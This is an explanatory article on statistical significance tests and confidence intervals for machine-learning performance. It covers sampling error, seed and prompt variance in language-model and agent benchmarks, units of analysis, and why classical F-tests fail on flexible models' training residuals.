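# Significance tests and confidence intervals for machine-learning performance

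## What a performance score, a residual and a significance test are

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer has learned from examples. It might predict whether a blood cell contains malaria parasites, or what a house will sell for. Researchers usually sum up how good the predictions are in one number, called a performance score, such as "87% of cells classified correctly". That number comes from a limited set of cases, and another set of the same size would give a slightly different score. Significance tests and confidence intervals are the standard statistical tools for estimating how much of a score, or of a gap between two scores, could be luck.

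The best-known versions of these tools grew up around linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and the errors are supposed to be independent, equally variable and normal (bell-shaped). Most machine-learning models come with no such guarantee, and many papers leave the tools out altogether. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recalls reviewing five papers for a leading conference and finding a satisfactory comparison of models in only one. Five papers is an anecdote, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, contains the same complaint: researchers largely treat a benchmark score as an exact measurement and print it without an error bar. (A benchmark is a shared set of test cases on which different groups try their models.)

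### From single errors to a score

When the target is a number, the error on one case is the residual, the observed value minus the prediction. If a house sells for 300,000 and the model predicted 310,000, the residual is −10,000.

A loss function turns each error into a penalty, and the score is usually the average penalty. If three residuals are 2, −1 and 3, their squares are 4, 1 and 9, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 4.67. Its square root, the RMSE, is 2.16 and has the same units as the target. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and averages 2, 1 and 3, which gives 2. If the target is a category, the common choice is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that.

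The choice of loss comes before any statistics, because a significance test cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. A missed infection, for example, may matter far more than a false alarm, but the 0/1 loss counts both equally. Williams advises choosing the measure that best fits the model's practical use.

### Why training error is too low

Researchers normally split their data before they start. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes the usual split as perhaps two thirds of the cases for training and one third for testing. The learning algorithm sets the model's parameters from the training data. It doesn't learn some settings, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, so researchers choose those by comparing candidates on a further portion, the validation data. They hold back the test data until the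 end, and Raschka advises using them only once. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the custom as "Anything goes on the training set", with the test set used to rank the models.

This problem arises because fitting searches for the parameters that make the training errors small. The parameters it finds reflect both real patterns and chance features of the particular training cases. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) derives an exact formula for the size of this effect in linear regression. Suppose a model with *p* adjustable weights is fitted to *n* cases whose outcomes contain unpredictable noise with variance σ².

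- Someone who knew the true weights would still face the noise, and the squared errors would add up to *n*σ² on average.
- Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks whichever weights give the smallest total on this particular sample. It therefore gets below that figure, to (*n* − *p*)σ².
- On fresh outcomes for the same inputs, the fitted weights are slightly off, because they followed the old noise. That adds *p*σ², and the total is (*n* + *p*)σ².

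With 100 cases (*n*), 10 weights (*p*) and a noise variance (σ²) of 1, the mean squared error averages 0.9 in training and 1.1 on new outcomes. With 50 weights, the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. Adding weights lowers the training error but raises the error on new outcomes, assuming the extra weights add no real pattern. The average gap between the two errors is 2σ²*p*/*n*, which also appears in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017). The statistician Bradley Efron called this gap "optimism", a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to his 1986 work.

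Other kinds of model lack such a simple formula, but the same mechanism applies. Under squared error, the optimism depends on how strongly each fitted value moves with its own observed outcome. A model flexible enough to reproduce every training outcome has training residuals of zero, whether or not it predicts new outcomes well. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe an image classifier with more than 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. It classified all the training images correctly, and between 86% and 89% of the test images, depending on the training settings. They also describe an experiment with random training labels, in which the training loss still went to zero but test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

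This is why the rest of the subject relies on held-out errors, meaning errors on cases that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. A held-out error is a fair guide to future error only as far as the held-out cases resemble the future ones. Netflix ran a public contest to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film, and its held-out ratings differed from its training ratings, partly because rating habits had changed over time. A simple model with one adjustment per customer and one per film had an RMSE of 0.9161 in training and 0.9841 on held-out ratings. Optimism doesn't explain the whole difference, because the RMSE from predicting the same constant for every rating, which leaves almost nothing to overfit, also rose from 1.0846 to 1.1296.

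### Luck in the test set

Even a representative test set is a sample, so the score on it will differ somewhat from the score over all such cases. This difference is called sampling error. For example, at the end of the Netflix contest, the two best teams had RMSEs of 0.8553 and 0.8554 on the data behind the public leaderboard, and both had 0.8567 on the final test data. Each team's score changed by more than ten times the original gap between them. The team that had been behind by 0.0001 won the prize because it had submitted 20 minutes before its rival.

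The **standard error** is the standard deviation that a score would show over repeated samples, and it measures the typical size of sampling error. For an average over independent cases, it is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √*n*. NIST, the US standards agency, applies this formula to simple averages of language-model results. If a spam filter sorts 80 of 100 messages correctly, the results are ones and zeros with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√100, or 4 percentage points. Halving it to 2 points would take 400 messages.

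A **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the standard error. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of 80% gives a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If someone drew many sets of messages and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the filter's true accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that any one computed interval either contains the true value or does not.

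A significance test begins with a **null hypothesis**, a claim that the analyst tries to reject. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten yes-or-no cases right, and the null hypothesis is that it does no better than tossing a coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 56 of them give eight or more right answers. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 56/1,024, or about 0.055. "Extreme" means "high" in this case, because only a high count would be evidence that the classifier does better than a coin.

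Greenland and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes much more than the null hypothesis, including that nobody selected the result for its small p-value. If a researcher tries ten classifiers and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, that assumption is false, and the reported 0.055 understates how often chance alone would produce a p-value that small.

Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis, and call the result "statistically significant", when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, most often 0.05. Eight right out of ten just fails. Nine right gives 0.011 and passes. That settles how the test behaves in the long run:

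- Its **false positive rate** is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. A coin gets nine or ten right in 11 of the 1,024 ways, so the rate is about 1%. (It is well under the permitted 5% because the count moves in whole steps.)
- Its **power** is how often it detects a difference of a given size that really exists. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets nine or ten right in about 38% of such tests.

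So this test would miss a quite useful classifier more often than not. Using more cases fixes this. With 100 cases, 59 right answers are enough to reject the hypothesis that the classifier is guessing like a coin flip, and a classifier with 80% accuracy will almost never get fewer than 59 right.

### Two common misreadings

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. Working out that chance also requires knowing how often such hypotheses are true in the first place. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to a model, of which 90 do nothing and 10 help, and tests each with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 50%. On average, 4.5 of the useless changes and 5 of the useful ones will be significant. Even though every test worked as intended, nearly half of the significant results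 are false positives.

The opposite mistake is to take a large p-value as proof that two things are equal. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, states that many other hypotheses may fit the data as well as the null hypothesis, or better. In the ten-case test, eight right answers do not rule out coin-flipping at the 0.05 level, but a true accuracy of 80% fits them much better. An exact 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%, so ten cases are too few to conclude much about it.

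*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Among Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the review also found survey questions whose "correct" answers were ambiguous or wrong. Still, the students' results are a decent argument for reporting the confidence interval.

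### Two classifiers on 1,000 cases

Suppose that a researcher tries two classifiers, A and B, on the same 1,000 held-out cases. A gets 870 right and B gets 850, so a paper would report accuracies of 87% and 85%. The full record holds more than those two numbers:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

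A leads by 2 points on this test set, but it might not come out ahead over all the cases of this kind that the researcher could have drawn. According to *evalci*, a gap of 2 points is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items, and this test set is smaller.

A and B were tested on the same cases, so we can make a paired comparison, case by case. On 900 of the cases, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't help separate them. Raschka notes that the interesting cells in a table like this one are the two where the models disagree. Only A was right on 60 cases and only B was right on 40, which gives A its lead of 20. The same two accuracies could have come from 20 cases where only A was right and none where only B was, a much more one-sided result. A reader who saw only "87% against 85%" could not tell which had happened.

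Judging whether 60 against 40 is more than luck requires a significance test. Can an analyst validly apply the classical tests of linear regression, such as the F-test, to the errors of models like these? If not, what should replace them? And why do so many papers report only the score?

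## Deciding what the result is meant to hold for

Classifier A got 870 of the 1,000 cases right and B got 850, and the researcher wants to write that A is better. That could mean that this trained copy of A will make fewer mistakes on new cases than this trained copy of B. It could also mean that A's training procedure would usually produce the better classifier if someone ran both procedures on fresh training data, or that A's procedure tends to win on other problems too. Only A was right on 60 cases and only B was right on 40, which is decent evidence about the two trained copies. It is very weak evidence about the procedures, because each of them ran only once, and weaker still about other problems.

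The researcher has to decide what the result is meant to hold for before choosing a test, because that decision determines what the experiment must repeat and therefore which sources of variation the standard error should include.

### Fixed models and learning algorithms

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) draws the distinction with two imaginary products. One is a medical instrument that classifies blood cells. The company trains a classifier on cells that an expert has labelled, builds it into the instrument and sells it. Every customer gets the same classifier, so the company needs to know how accurate that classifier is. The other product is an email program that learns to filter junk mail by using the messages each user flags. The company ships the learning procedure and every user ends up with a different filter,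 so the company needs the procedure that works best on average.

The blood-cell classifier is a **fixed model**, a single trained predictor. The email program contains a **learning algorithm**, a procedure that would produce a different predictor if the data or the **seed** changed. The seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

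Dietterich's full scheme has nine questions. Eight concern a single domain, and they come from three either-or choices: classifiers or algorithms, estimating one accuracy or choosing between two candidates, and plentiful or scarce data. The ninth asks which algorithm will do better on new domains, and Dietterich thought it perhaps the hardest and most fundamental of all. The amount of data matters because a researcher with few cases may need all of them for training. No direct measurement of the resulting classifier is then possible, so researchers often estimate how well the algorithm does on training sets of about that size. A shortage of data can thus turn a question about a fixed model into one about an algorithm without anybody deciding that it should. (Dietterich's own 5×2 cross-validation test is for choosing between two algorithms when data are scarce.)

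Williams reduces the scheme to three comparisons: predictors on one task, learning algorithms on one task, and learning algorithms across tasks. He also borrows the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. A fixed factor has specific values the researcher cares about, such as A and B. A random factor has values drawn from a large set, and the researcher wants the result to hold for values that weren't drawn. So the experiment has to vary whatever the claim generalizes over, and the standard error has to reflect that variation.

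In *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux matches evaluations of fixed prediction rules to claims about applications, such as medicine, and evaluations of training procedures to claims about algorithms. Plenty of machine-learning research makes claims that don't match what it evaluated. For example, a paper that proposes a new training method, runs it once and reports the test score has measured a prediction rule but makes a claim about a procedure.

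### Test cases, training data, seeds and tuning

The choice of **test cases** matters for nearly every claim. The spam filter's margin of error was 8 points either side with 100 messages. Going by Varoquaux's figures, it would shrink to about 2.5 points with 1,000 messages and 0.8 with 10,000. One exception, from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), is a driving-theory test with published questions. If those questions are all that matters, there is no wider population to generalize to. Dietterich lists random labelling errors separately, since they set a minimum for the measured error rate however good the classifier is.

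The **training sample** matters for claims about a learning algorithm. Adding or deleting a few training cases can greatly change some models, and Dietterich singles out decision trees. This variation does not affect the blood-cell instrument, because it is already trained.

Whether to tune the random **seed** also depends on whether the claim is about a procedure or one fixed model. Varoquaux calls tuning seeds useless when the claim is about a procedure, because a seed that happens to do well on one training set will not keep that advantage on new training data. A company that ships one fixed model may reasonably train twenty copies with different seeds and keep the best, as long as it chooses using validation data and not the test set.

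The **hyperparameter search**, which looks for good settings such as the learning rate, also involves chance. If the claim covers the whole method, including tuning, the standard error should include the variation from the search. The researcher can hold the settings fixed if the claim is only about the algorithm at those settings.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each. For tuning, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three search methods. To vary the data, they drew new training sets at random from the existing cases and tested on cases left out of the draw.

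Changing the data moved the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and data order and tuning each contributed about as much as the initial weights. Much of the data effect seems to come from the limited number of test cases, because the simple formula for sampling error in an accuracy gave a value close to the observed variation. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on these tasks.

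Repeating everything, tuning included, is expensive. A hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, against 21 hours for tuning once and then varying the rest. The cheaper design has a weakness, which is that all its runs share one set of tuned settings and so their results are correlated. If each run has variance *V* and any two runs have correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* runs has variance

*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

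More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches *ρV*. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred runs give about as much precision as five independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights, the usual practice at the time, never gave more precision than about two full repetitions, however many runs they added. Varying everything except the tuning gave as much precision as between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

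### Newer measurements of seed variance

Those were small models by today's standards, and the ranking of sources of variation does not always carry over to larger ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a language model with different seeds on identical data and scoring it on a fixed test of 1,000 items. The sampling error for a test of that size was 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points over five seeds (a variance of 18.22). *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch. Substantial differences remained when the data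 order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

Other results vary less between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives scores from three runs on ten tasks. Scores on single tasks differed by up to 1.7 points, but the three averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This probably understates the variation, because the runs shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data for the last 10%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three full training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds. The new method produced large gains on two text-completion tests with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

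Seed variance depends on the model and the benchmark, so no standard figure applies to every experiment. An average over many tasks can be stable even when the scores on individual tasks are not. A gain of a point or less from one training run is weak evidence about a training method unless someone has measured the variation between seeds on that benchmark.

### Sampled answers and prompts

Bouthillier and colleagues noted that if outsiders can't retrain a supplier's model, the test data are the only source of variation left. Language models are an exception because they usually generate text partly at random, so a fixed model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

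Wang splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and prediction variance from the model giving different answers to the same question. Two models might each have 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, but one has an 80% chance of getting each question right, while the other always gets the same 800 right and the other 200 wrong. After one run, the standard error is 1.26 points for both. If the researcher averages many answers per question, the first model's standard error falls towards zero, while the second's stays at 1.26 points.

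Real models lie in between. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that prediction noise was typically the larger part of the total noise, so it is worth sampling several answers to each question. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, averaging over repeated answers cut the difference needed for significance in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

Agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools, also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Even with the temperature (the degree of randomness in word choice) set to zero, one agent ranged from 19.8% to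 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers group requests introduce small differences that grow over a long task. That agent's standard deviation was 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs are normally about three standard deviations apart. A single-run gain of 2 points therefore means little here. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the study's power analysis, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

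Scores vary more between runs when the test is small, because each question counts for more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the same model's scores varied by up to 15% across 20 runs of a 30-question mathematics test, where each question is worth more than 3 points.

Prompt wording is harder to classify as random or fixed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats equivalent wordings as a random factor, like questions and repeated answers, so averaging over more of them shrinks their effect. He treats temperature and the scoring method as fixed choices. Repeating the same design does not average out their effects, and he recommends reporting how the result changes when they change.

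But whether two wordings are equivalent depends on the claim. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) rewrote reasoning problems, mostly arithmetic, in an emotional tone without changing any numbers. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points across eighteen models, but ordinary paraphrases caused no such drop. Averaging over a hundred calm paraphrases would therefore give a precise estimate of accuracy for calm users, but that estimate would be too high for angry ones.

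### Five seeds and 1,000 cases

Classifier A has 87% accuracy on 1,000 cases, so its standard error from the choice of test cases is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000), or 1.06 percentage points. If the claim is about this trained copy, that is the whole standard error, and other seeds are irrelevant.

Now suppose that the claim is about A's learning algorithm. The researcher retrains it with several seeds on the same training data, and the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Treating the two sources as independent, their variances add, and the average over *k* seeds has a standard error of

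√(1.06² + 0.8²/*k*).

The uncertainty is 1.33 points with one seed, 1.12 with five and 1.08 with twenty. No number of seeds can bring it below 1.06, because every model is tested on the same 1,000 cases. With five seeds and four times as many test cases, it would fall to 0.64.

The sum is slightly too large because the 1.06 already includes some seed variation, from cases that A gets right with one seed and wrong with another. If A had an even chance of being right on a tenth of the cases, the part due to the test cases alone would be 0.94. Computing that part from each case's average result over the five models removes most of the double counting. A bigger problem is that all five models were trained on the same data, so the 1.12 leaves out the variation between training samples.

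### An interval for a fixed set of tasks

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) studied whether elaborate control software improves the results of agents that build machine-learning models for past data-science competitions. Their plain agent, working in one long session, won a medal in 55.7% of attempts on a set of 14 competitions, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 62.9%.

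To get the interval, they kept the 14 competitions fixed. For each one, they drew at random, with replacement, from its runs, recalculated the overall average, and repeated this many times. The interval therefore reflects the variation between the agent's runs on those competitions, but not the choice of competitions. Suppose an agent won a medal in every run on eight of them and in no run on the other six. Every redraw would give 57%, so the interval would have no width. Yet if the 14 were a random sample of competitions, the standard error for competitions in general would be about 13 points. The 14 weren't a random sample, because Brilliantov and colleagues had removed tasks that a weak model could solve and tasks that a strong one could not.

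This design is reasonable for a claim about the benchmark, and three 24-hour runs on each of the full benchmark's 75 tasks would take thousands of hours of processor time. Leaving out the choice of tasks matters more for some findings than for others. On a larger set of 29 tasks, the biggest gap between two search strategies was 2.71 percentile points, with an interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Allowing for the choice of tasks would normally widen that interval, which would still include zero. The plain agent's lead in medal rate over the search strategies is less secure, because the lower ends of those intervals were between 0.4 and 5.6 points, and wider intervals might include zero. Those differences are significant for these 29 tasks, but a claim about new competitions would need more support. Brilliantov and colleagues also used a second benchmark of 40 scientific tasks, where the plain agent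 again did about as well as or better than the two more elaborate systems they tested.

The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher counts as one independent observation when calculating the standard error. It follows from the claim:

| Claim | Unit of analysis | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model will do this well on new cases | Test case, or a group of related cases such as one patient's scans | One model and many test cases |
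| This language model will do this well on new questions | Question, after averaging its repeated answers | Many questions, ideally with several answers to each |
| This agent does this well on these particular tasks | Run | Several runs on every task |
| This algorithm does this well on this training set and these test cases, whatever the seed | Training run | Several seeds |
| This algorithm will do this well on new training data from the same source | Training set | Several training sets, with a new seed for each, and a large test set |
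| This method will do this well on new kinds of problem | Dataset or task | Many datasets, chosen to represent the problems in the claim |

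## Applying the classical F-test to a model's residuals

The F-test is a standard test of whether the predictors in a linear regression explain more than useless ones would. Its formula needs only the outcomes, the predictions and a count of the predictors. Any model that predicts a number has similar quantities, so the formula can also be applied to a random forest or a neural network. The result is usually meaningless when the residuals come from the training data, because of how the test is derived.

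### How the F-test works

Suppose that a researcher fits a linear model with an intercept and *P* predictors to *N* cases by least squares. The null hypothesis is that all *P* slopes are zero. If *y* is an outcome, *ȳ* the average outcome and *ŷ* a prediction, the variation in the outcomes splits exactly into two parts:

Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)² = Σ(*ŷ* − *ȳ*)² + Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)².

The first part on the right is the explained sum of squares and the second is the residual sum of squares.

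Useless predictors still explain something, because least squares adjusts the weights to fit the noise. To find out how much, we can treat the *N* outcomes as a single point in a space of *N* dimensions. Fitting the average uses up one direction in that space and fitting the slopes uses up *P* more, so the residuals can vary only in the remaining *N* − *P* − 1. These counts are the **degrees of freedom**. If the errors are independent with the same variance σ², each direction contributes σ² on average. Under the null hypothesis, the explained sum therefore averages *P*σ² and the residual sum averages (*N* − *P* − 1)σ². Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives two estimates of the same noise variance, and F is their ratio:

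F = [explained sum / *P*] / [residual sum / (*N* − *P* − 1)].

If the errors are also normal, the two sums are independent of each other and σ² cancels out, so F follows a known distribution that depends only on the two counts. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) describes t-tests and F-tests as comparisons of the lengths of normal random vectors after projection onto different subspaces.

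F is often easier to calculate from *R*², the share of the variation the model explains. Suppose a model with five predictors has an *R*² of 0.12 on 100 cases. Then F = (0.12/5) / (0.88/94) = 2.56, and with 5 and 94 degrees of freedom the p-value is about 0.03. The result is significant, but five useless predictors would explain about 5% of the variation on average (5/99), so a good part of the 12% may be luck.

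A more general version compares nested models, where the larger model contains all the predictors of the smaller one plus *q* others. If the extra predictors reduce the residual sum from *S*₀ to *S*₁, and the larger model has *P* predictors in total, then

F = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *q*] / [*S*₁ / (*N* − *P* − 1)].

Suppose the first two of the five predictors have an *R*² of 0.08 on their own. The other three add 0.04, so F = (0.04/3) / (0.88/94) = 1.42, with a p-value of about 0.24. The five predictors together are significant, but there is little evidence that the last three add anything. The formula can't compare a linear regression with a random forest, because neither model is nested in the other.

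According to *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), which deals with contests between pairs of items, the F-test is the most powerful unbiased test when its assumptions hold. But that depends on including the right predictors. In one of the paper's simulations, an F-test with ten wrong predictors detected a real effect only 35% of the time, well below the rate for a less specific test.

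### When the assumptions fail

Non-normal errors are the least serious problem in a large sample. A least-squares slope is a weighted sum over all the cases, and such sums become close to normal as *N* grows, whatever the distribution of the individual errors. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) note in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the usual standard errors are valid in large samples without normality, provided that the true relationship is linear and the error variance is constant. With 20 cases and a few extreme outcomes, the p-value may be quite inaccurate.

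More data does not fix unequal error variance. If house prices are harder to predict for large houses than for small ones, the usual formula gives the wrong standard error at any sample size. For one predictor *x*, measured from its own average, the squared standard error of the slope is roughly

- usual formula: (average *r*²) / Σ*x*²
- robust formula: Σ*x*²*r*² / (Σ*x*²)²

where *r* is a residual. The usual formula averages the squared residuals before doing anything else. The robust formula, also known as the sandwich estimator, keeps each squared residual together with its own *x*. Errors at extreme values of *x* have the most influence on the slope, so they should count for more.

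Suppose that *x* takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 at the two ends and 1 in the middle. The true standard error is then 1.28 times the usual one, and a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of about 13%. If the standard deviation is instead 1 at the ends and 3 in the middle, the true standard error is 0.6 times the usual one. The false positive rate falls to about 0.1%, and the test loses power.

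Differences of this size occur in real data. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial property, the t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) was 2.82 under the usual formula but 1.53 under the robust one, below the cut-off of about 2. For median income, it grew in magnitude, from −0.98 to −1.70. They also computed standard errors with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole cases at random with replacement and refits the model. These were within 6% of the robust standard errors for every predictor.

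To test several slopes at once, analysts can replace the usual F-test with a Wald test that uses the robust variances. This is a sensible default with a few hundred cases or more. In small samples the robust formula is only approximately justified, although the variants HC1 to HC3 adjust for residuals that tend to be smaller than the true errors. Buja and colleagues add that robust standard errors can be inefficient when the ordinary model is correct and are very sensitive to outliers.

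Dependence between cases is worse, because neither formula allows for it. Suppose someone enters each of a hospital's 100 patients four times, with the same predictors and the same outcome. Five useless predictors with a typical *R*² of 0.05 give an F of 0.99 on the 100 patients, which is far from significant. On the 400 rows *R*² is still 0.05, but the residual degrees of freedom rise from 94 to 394, which raises F to 4.15 and lowers the p-value to about 0.001. Few datasets contain exact copies, but repeated scans of one patient or daily readings from one sensor have the same effect to a lesser degree. The analyst has to use one row per patient, or a version of the robust formula that treats each patient's rows as a group.

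The last assumption is that the true relationship is linear. If it isn't, Buja and colleagues still define the slopes as those of the best linear approximation, the one with the smallest mean squared error over the whole population. This approximation depends on which values of the predictors are common. Suppose *y* is exactly *x*². If *x* is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3. The slope is 1 if *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and zero if it is spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the last case, the null hypothesis of the F-test is true even though *x* completely determines *y*.

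The usual F-test also has the wrong error rate here. The straight line fits worst at the two ends, which has the same effect as larger errors there, so even in a huge sample the test rejects the true null hypothesis about 12% of the time. The robust formula corrects this too, as Buja and colleagues emphasize. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends treating every regression as a best approximation and using robust or bootstrap standard errors. A significant result then shows that the best linear approximation isn't flat, but the predictors may still be useful if the result is not significant.

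### Training residuals of flexible models

A one-nearest-neighbour model predicts that each case will have the same outcome as the most similar case in the training data. A training case is most similar to itself, so if no two cases have identical inputs, all the training residuals are zero, even when the outcomes are pure noise. The residual sum of squares in the denominator of F is then zero, and F is infinite.

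The F-test also fails for less extreme models, though less obviously. Suppose a model predicts the average of the five nearest outcomes, including the case's own, and a researcher fits it to 100 cases of pure noise with five inputs. Each prediction averages five independent noise values, so it has a fifth of their variance, and the residual has the other four fifths. If σ² is 1, the residual sum of squares is about 80 and the explained sum of squares about 19. If the researcher sets *P* to 5 because there are five inputs, a typical sample appears highly significant, with F = (19/5) / (80/94) = 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.001.

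The mistake is in the degrees of freedom. In a linear model with five predictors, the fit can follow the noise in only five directions besides the average. The nearest-neighbour model follows it in many more, and the researcher can't work out how many from the number of inputs.

### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians have tried to replace the count of predictors with a measure of how closely a model follows its training data. The usual definition is

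df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(*yᵢ*, *ŷᵢ*),

where the covariance measures how strongly each prediction moves with its own training outcome when the noise changes. In linear regression this equals the number of fitted weights. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, credit Ye with a 1998 version that works for any fitting procedure. The analyst nudges an outcome slightly, refits the model and records how far the prediction for that case moves. Adding up these sensitivities over all the cases gives the "generalized" degrees of freedom.

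In the five-neighbour model, raising an outcome by 1 raises the prediction for that case by 1/5, so 100 cases give 20 effective degrees of freedom, one of which is used to estimate the average. Replacing 5 and 94 with 19 and 80 gives F = (19/19) / (80/80) = 1, as expected for pure noise. If the cases fell into 20 separate groups of five mutual neighbours, this would be an exact F-test of whether the group averages differ. Normally the neighbourhoods overlap, and then the ratio is about right on average but doesn't follow the F distribution exactly.

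Degrees of freedom (df) are a sound basis for correcting the training error, because the optimism formula for linear regression holds for any fitting procedure once df replaces the number of weights. An F-test also requires the explained and residual sums of squares to follow particular distributions, and several results show that this requirement can fail badly.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that a model that reproduces every training outcome has exactly *N* effective degrees of freedom. That leaves none for the residuals, so the denominator of F becomes 0/0. The effective degrees of freedom are the same for every such model, whether it predicts new cases well or badly. Patil and colleagues propose a new definition, based on errors at new inputs, that distinguishes such models. But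 their calculation starts from an estimate of the error on new cases, and a researcher who has held-out errors to make that estimate can test those errors directly.

Searching for predictors also uses degrees of freedom. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, simulated best-subset regression, which tries combinations of predictors and keeps one that fits well without using too many. With ten candidates and 20 cases, models that kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average used about nine degrees of freedom. The lasso also selects predictors, but it shrinks their slopes towards zero and, on average, uses only one degree of freedom for each predictor it keeps. An ordinary F-test after a search does not count the extra degrees of freedom the search used. If a researcher picks the best of 50 unrelated, useless predictors and tests it as though it were the only candidate,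 the p-value will be below 0.05 about 92% of the time.

Janson and colleagues go further and call effective degrees of freedom "a flawed metaphor". Their simplest example has two outcomes, each with a true mean of 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The procedure may fit only one outcome and must predict zero for the other, so it fits the larger one. A tiny change in the noise can switch the choice and move both predictions by about 10,000. The covariance between outcomes and predictions is therefore very large, which gives the model about 5,630 effective degrees of freedom from two data points. Subtracting that from *N* would leave the residuals with negative degrees of freedom.

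Janson and colleagues found a second example in a regression with 50 cases and 15 predictors, though they had to try a few random datasets before finding a clear one. Some of the smaller subsets had more than 15 effective degrees of freedom, while the full model has exactly 15. They accept that the measure describes how far training error understates error on new data, but they object to interpreting it as the size of a model, which is close to what an F-test requires.

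The number of weights in a neural network can overstate or understate its effective degrees of freedom. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) fitted small networks to 200 yes-or-no outcomes that were pure noise. A network with eight continuous inputs and 21 weights had about 36 effective degrees of freedom. Another network had 41 weights but only about 3.7 effective degrees of freedom, because its two yes-or-no inputs have just four possible combinations. Zhou and Landsittel needed between 1,000 and 20,000 refits for each estimate, depending on how many outcomes they flipped at once.

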